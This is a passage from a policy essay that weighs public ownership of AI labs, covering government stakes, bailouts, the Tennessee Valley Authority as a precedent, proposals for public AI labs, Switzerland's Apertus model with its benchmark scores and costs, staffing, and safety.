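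Mike Masnick is harsher in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). He describes the 5% as a cut that Trump demands for leaving the companies alone, and he mocks the investors who called Biden's mild AI rules an attack on capitalism but have not complained about the 5%. The timing gives him some support, since OpenAI made its offer in a year when the government had shown how much it could hurt a lab. Kalash also thinks a small stake could protect companies politically, but he considers that a danger and wants open tenders and audits to prevent it.

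Equal stakes in every large lab would remove the state's reason to favor one, but they would also give all the competitors a shared owner. Such an owner gains little when one lab cuts its prices to take customers from another. For this reason, American law generally stops the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the public directors have the same goals.

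A common owner could help contain danger, though. The labs say they would like to slow down together, but antitrust law makes that risky for them. A commission with half the board seats at every lab could press them all to delay, but jointly delaying product releases looks a lot like the coordination the bill forbids. If Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, as he says he does, the bill needs a clear exception for safety.

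### Who pays if a lab fails?

Masnick asks who would bear the losses if AI shares fell. Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing even if the bubble burst (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). He is right in the narrow sense that the public would pay nothing for its shares, but families and schools that had come to rely on the payments would still suffer.

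The greater worry is a government rescue, which is a real possibility given OpenAI's losses. Investors who expected one might lend to a half-public lab on easier terms, and the lab could then take larger risks. The bill sensibly prohibits giving the fund's money to a failing AI company, but a later Congress could use other money.

David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. His argument also counts against government shareholdings, though he wasn't discussing them, because a government finds it easier to let a company fail if it doesn't own any of it. His complaint about regulatory capture also applies, since a state that owned the largest labs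 would have a reason to write rules that kept newcomers out.

Kalash also opposes rescues, and suggests terms the government should negotiate instead whenever it supports a lab with money or computing power. The lab could promise to keep essential public services running if it failed, and could leave its safety records and the systems needed to run its models with a third party. These terms are a good idea even for a government that owns no shares, because a hospital or an army that relied on a model would need it to keep working during the bankruptcy.

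### Pressure on managers

Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. After the deal, Trump praised Tan. Opponents of public shareholding can reasonably ask whether Intel agreed to the terms freely, and what a president might demand of a company whose shares he controlled.

But the government can press a company's managers without owning shares in it. In November 2026 Nvidia's board brought back Huang, less than two weeks after he had left over alleged corporate misconduct. Trump said he had talked the directors into it, according to NDTV Profit's *US To Take Stake In Nvidia?*. Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board and said the directors had decided independently. The government owned no part of Nvidia at the time, but it controlled which chips Nvidia could sell to China, which may be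 a better source of influence than shares.

Sanders's bill would at least make some of the influence visible, because the commission would have to publish every vote it cast. But a president could still apply pressure by telephone, which leaves no such record, and the public directors would give him more people to pressure.

### Thierer's objection, and taxes instead

In his paper for the R Street Institute, Thierer rejects every version of public ownership, from full nationalisation to a voluntary 5% stake. He thinks they all assume that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. In his view, nobody knows in advance which designs and products will be best, and people find out through competition, in which many companies try and most fail. Once the state is a part owner, officials have to decide which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are worth developing. He expects this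 to damage innovation and free speech, whether the plan comes from socialists, national security officials or the labs themselves.

This is a strong argument against Sanders's bill, whose directors would have votes, board seats and five goals that often conflict. A public director might also press a lab to change its model's answers about the government. The argument is much less convincing against a small holding with no votes. Britain's directors left BP's commercial decisions alone for decades, and the US government has promised to vote with Intel's board, which leaves it very little to decide. Thierer could answer that small stakes tend to grow, and Trump's regret about not asking Intel for more suggests that he would like larger ones.

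He would rather use broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A tax on profits is much like a shareholding without votes. The federal government already takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than the 5% of its shares that Altman has offered. The tax also creates no board seats and no government portfolio to protect. Raising the rate would reach companies that profit from using AI, which a fund of AI shares would miss.

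A shareholding has some advantages over a tax. A lab can be worth a trillion dollars for years before it makes a taxable profit, and companies are good at moving profits to countries with lower rates. Shares give the state part of that value immediately and are harder to hide than profits. If the aim is only to give the public some of the gains, either a small passive fund or a somewhat higher tax would work, and a government could sensibly use both.

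## Public AI laboratories and the Tennessee Valley Authority

A government that doesn't want to regulate, split or buy the private labs could build its own AI. The main American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that has sold electricity since the 1930s, at first in competition with private companies. Some advocates of public AI want a similar rival to the labs. Others want the state to take over labs that go bankrupt, but the TVA is not a precedent for that.

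### Muscle Shoals

During the First World War the United States needed nitrates for explosives, and most of them came by ship from Chile. Germany had a better way of making them but kept it from the Americans, and the alternative process used enormous amounts of electricity, as Kim explains. President Wilson's government therefore started building two nitrate plants and a large dam at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, but the war ended before they were of much use.

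In 1921 Henry Ford offered $5 million for plants that had cost about $80 million, and asked to lease the dam for a century. He promised cheap fertiliser for southern farmers and an industrial city with a million jobs, and speculators drove up the price of land nearby. The House of Representatives accepted his offer in 1924. Senator George Norris, who chaired the Senate's agriculture committee, blocked it because he thought it gave away a public resource. Ford withdrew the offer that October. Norris then got two bills for public operation through Congress, but presidents Coolidge and Hoover each vetoed one.

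Franklin Roosevelt signed the Tennessee Valley Authority Act in May 1933. It set up a government corporation under three directors, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The corporation could make fertiliser, generate electricity, and build dams to control floods and help shipping. It had to give towns and cooperatives priority when it sold power. Congress also exempted it from the ordinary civil service hiring rules.

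### The yardstick

State commissions set the prices of private power companies but relied heavily on the companies' own accounts of their costs. Roosevelt argued in his 1932 campaign that public power plants could serve as a "yardstick". If a public producer covered its costs at a much lower price, the companies would have to explain why they couldn't do the same.

The TVA initially charged households 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 they used each month. A family that used 50 paid $1.50, compared with about $2.75 at the national average price of 5.5 cents. Private suppliers also risked losing customers, because a town that disliked its supplier could borrow from the federal government, build its own local network and buy TVA power. Nearby private companies cut their prices, and their customers often then used much more electricity. Prices were already falling across the country,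 though, so the TVA wasn't responsible for the whole drop.

Wendell Willkie, who ran the largest private power group in the region, said the TVA's rates were an unfair yardstick for private companies. The TVA paid no federal taxes and had cheap government money. It also assigned only about half the cost of its first dams to electricity and the rest to flood control and shipping. He had a point, because a low public price may mean that a private company is overcharging, or only that taxpayers are covering part of the cost.

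In 1939 Willkie sold his Tennessee business to the TVA and local public bodies for $78.6 million. The TVA, which was supposed to be a yardstick for judging the private company, had replaced it, and has had little private competition in most of its territory since.

### What the Tennessee Valley gained

The best-known study of the TVA's economic effects is Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti's *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014). The valley was unusually poor and might have caught up with the rest of the country without the TVA. So besides comparing its 163 counties with the rest of the country, Kline and Moretti compared them with regions where politicians had proposed similar authorities that Congress never approved. They adjusted for differences that existed before 1933.

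Manufacturing employment grew roughly 11% per decade faster in the TVA region than elsewhere between 1940 and 1960, and about 3% faster from 1960 to 2000, when most of the federal subsidies had ended. Farm employment also grew faster at first, but then lost those gains. Kline and Moretti estimated that the TVA's investments raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3%, which was worth more than the programme cost. Factories also tend to become more productive near other factories, but Kline and Moretti found that losses elsewhere roughly cancelled out the valley's gains from this effect.

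This is good evidence that a large public investment can pay off. It is weaker evidence for the yardstick, because Kline and Moretti measured the effect of the whole programme, including roads, canals and flood control, rather than how public prices affected private ones. Carl Kitchens's 2014 study of the electricity programme found little sign that it made counties grow faster than others in the Southeast. One possible reason is that customers of private utilities nearby were also getting cheaper power, which would mean the yardstick was working.

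### A public competitor

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) propose something close to a TVA for AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. The federal government would build its own data centres, train models in them, organise public data for training and hire the necessary staff. Private labs would keep operating, under the kind of rules on separation and equal treatment that Narechania and Sitaraman took from railway law.

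They mainly want to make the government less dependent on a few firms. They cite Elon Musk's refusal to provide his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. They also think public models would lower prices even if only the government could use them, since contractors would know that an agency could do the work itself. And a public lab could work on unprofitable problems, such as veterans' benefits or AI safety.

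In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who builds AI infrastructure and used to work on government supercomputers, doubts that a successful technology company would ever withhold an important product over a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes his doubt less convincing, although the company never cut off the military's access. The Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI suggests that competition between private labs gives the government some independence from any one of them.

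Most existing public AI programmes are not much like the TVA. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveyed nine governments and found that many buy from private firms or fund university networks. New York's Empire AI, for example, pays for a computing centre that researchers at several universities share. The federal pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI computing relies on donations from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The programme may help researchers, but it can't serve as a yardstick for the companies that donate to it.

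### A buyer for failed labs

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that frontier models are very expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are nearly as good. They propose that the government nationalize the labs if investors conclude that the companies will never make enough money.

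The proposal would split each lab in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, funded and overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes. Researchers would be on civil service pay and free to leave if they objected.

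The Vanderbilt plan adds a public competitor to a working market, while this one replaces companies that the market no longer supports. Schneier and Sanders support both. Two months earlier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) had argued for a public option that private labs would have to match or beat, and said the idea was not to seize corporate AI.

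The TVA is a poor precedent for a rescue, and Conrail is a better one. Several large railways in the north-east went bankrupt in the early 1970s, and in 1976 Conrail, a company that Congress had created, took over their lines. It kept the trains running, dropped unprofitable routes and eventually made money. The government spent about $7 billion on Conrail and sold it in 1987 for a little under $2 billion, so taxpayers lost most of what they had put in.

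A collapse would make a lab much cheaper to buy than Anthropic is today. Bankruptcy law also lets a company abandon many of its contracts, so the government might escape some of the lab's enormous commitments to buy computing power. But it would have to move fast, because researchers would start leaving as soon as their shares became worthless, and richer technology companies might bid for what was left.

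Judging by Anthropic's record listing, investors have not rejected the labs yet. OpenAI is closer to meeting the condition, given its losses, but it is still raising money. The case for buying a failed lab is also weak if competitors really give away models that are nearly as good, because the public would not lose much. But if the lab is too valuable to lose, the state would have to keep paying for new models. Schneier and Sanders would save money by training fewer of them and aiming for useful AI, not artificial general intelligence. That is a reasonable choice for a public lab, but the lab would probably no longer be at the frontier after a year or two.

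### Apertus

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in building a public model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. They excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and published the training data and code as well as the weights.

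*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with other open models. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for its larger versions and for open-weight models of similar size from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
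| General knowledge, in many languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, ten attempts allowed | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Common sense, in many languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Neither competitor was a frontier model by then, so the gap to the best systems was wider. Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that a specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, put the model about two years behind the best American ones at launch. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also read images and reasons better, but Artificialy still finds it weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

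A shortage of chips explains at most part of the gap. Meta trained a model with the same number of parameters on about the same amount of text, so the main training run used about as much computing power. Apertus had a narrower choice of data and, unlike most of its competitors, had not yet gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A government that wanted a better model would need people skilled in that later training as well as more computers.

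Apertus's developers say they are not trying to match the frontier. In the supercomputing centre's announcement of version 1.5 (CSCS, 2026), one of them describes the goal as trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations can build on. The canton of Ticino uses a version of Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of local parliamentary transcripts. But Liip, a Zurich digital agency, told Ibrahim that it had not yet used Apertus for client work because it didn't seem ready.

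### What public budgets buy

The total cost of Apertus is not public. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped pay for it, reports that the supercomputing centre gave more than 10 million hours of chip time to Apertus and related research. The body that oversees the federal universities had also provided a starting grant of 20 million francs. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained about spending 10 million francs on what he called a piece of modern art.

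The technical report gives enough detail to estimate the computing used to train Apertus. At 723 tokens a second each, 4,096 chips would take about 59 days to process 15 trillion tokens, or 5.8 million chip-hours. That would cost about $14 million, assuming a chip rents for $2.50 an hour. The usual rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at six times the parameters times the tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, is about 80 times that.

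OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply that it spent about $20.9 billion, or $227 million a day. The table shows how long public budgets would last at that rate.

| Public budget | Amount | Time for OpenAI to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss chip time, 10 million hours at $2.50 | $25 million | Under 3 hours |
| US Department of Energy's 2024 request for its AI programme | $455 million | 2 days |
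| India's national AI programme, over five years | About $1.2 billion | 5 days |
| All federal research and development | About $200 billion a year | 2.4 years |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI spends much of its money running ChatGPT for about a billion people. But a public lab would still need tens of billions of dollars a year to lead the field. The United States could afford that if Congress cared enough, whereas most other countries could not do it alone.

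Lockwood thinks even the American government should not try to build a parallel set of frontier models, a project he calls "not tractable" and very expensive by government standards. He also asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since idle chips lose money every day. He argues that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already get good supercomputers by working with private suppliers, and that a fully public system would lose that experience.

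### Would anyone work there?

Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", and he replies that no such staff exist in AI. He says a government would have to offer competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers to keep good people. Some researchers would have to earn more than the president's $400,000 a year.

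This is a serious problem for Schneier and Sanders, who want to keep the labs' "remarkably talented" staff but put them on civil service pay, which for most jobs is capped just below $200,000. Some would accept that for the mission, but a lab can't count on the mission to keep hundreds of specialists while private competitors offer them millions.

Congress could get round the pay limit by letting a public AI lab set its own salaries, as the TVA still does, or by having a contractor run the lab, as at Los Alamos. The TVA paid its chief executive about $8 million in 2019, twenty times what the president earned. Politicians complained, but the money came from electricity customers, not taxes. A lab with no paying customers would have to defend its salaries every time it asked for money.

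### Does a public model have to lead?

Supporters of public AI can reply that it doesn't need the best researchers, because a public model can be useful without being the best. The Ticino migration office needs accurate translation and control over its documents, not a system that can prove new theorems. It could have run a Chinese or American open-weight model on its own computers, but with Apertus it could also find out what data the model was trained on. Apertus's developers also put unusual effort into small languages such as Romansh, which private labs have little reason to do.

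The claim about prices is weaker. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, so anyone could compare the TVA's price with a private company's. AI models differ in quality, so a much weaker free model does not force OpenAI to cut its price. Open-weight models from private companies already put pressure on prices, and several of them are better than Apertus. A public model would have to be at least as good as those to affect prices much. Even then, its price might mislead people, as Willkie said the TVA's did, if it left out the cost of a public supercomputer and university salaries.

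A public supplier of computing power would be a closer match for the TVA. An hour on a given chip is much the same product whoever owns it, and cloud computing is more concentrated than the market for models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has also published a plan by Joel Dodge for a public cloud that would use the Defense Production Act. Such a cloud could publish its costs and rent chips to small labs and universities on equal terms. But it would have to buy most of its chips from Nvidia, so it might reduce the cloud companies' profits without reducing Nvidia's.

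### Little protection from private labs

A public lab could help with three of the four aims. It might make markets a little fairer, and it would give officials authority over its own models, though not over other labs' models. The public would share in the gains through cheaper or better services, and would receive a dividend only if the lab made a profit.

A public lab would do little to contain danger, because OpenAI and Anthropic could go on training whatever they liked. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that if a dangerous superintelligence appears, public employees in a classified facility should be the first to deal with it. They expect less pressure there to release it early, and point to the government's experience of guarding nuclear weapons. Lockwood replies that private labs protect their facilities just as well, but the Hugging Face breach casts doubt on that. Still, the government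 would be the first to deal with such a system only if its own lab built it first, and the plan leaves every private competitor free to overtake that lab.

Another frontier lab could add to the risk. In the earlier invented example, where each lab has a 5% chance of disaster, adding a sixth lab would raise the combined risk from about 23% to about 26%. Public ownership would not necessarily make the new lab careful. In December 2008 a storage pond at a TVA power station in Kingston, Tennessee, burst and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash sludge. And if a public lab published everything, as the Apertus team does, anyone could copy its models' most dangerous abilities.

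Taking over a bankrupt lab would let officials control what it trains next. But the labs most likely to go bankrupt are not necessarily the most dangerous, and the successful ones would stay private.

The best safety argument for a public lab is that it would employ people who know how to train large models and don't depend on a private lab for their salaries. The government badly needs such people to test models and to judge what companies tell it. They would still need a law that let them enter private labs and stop a training run.
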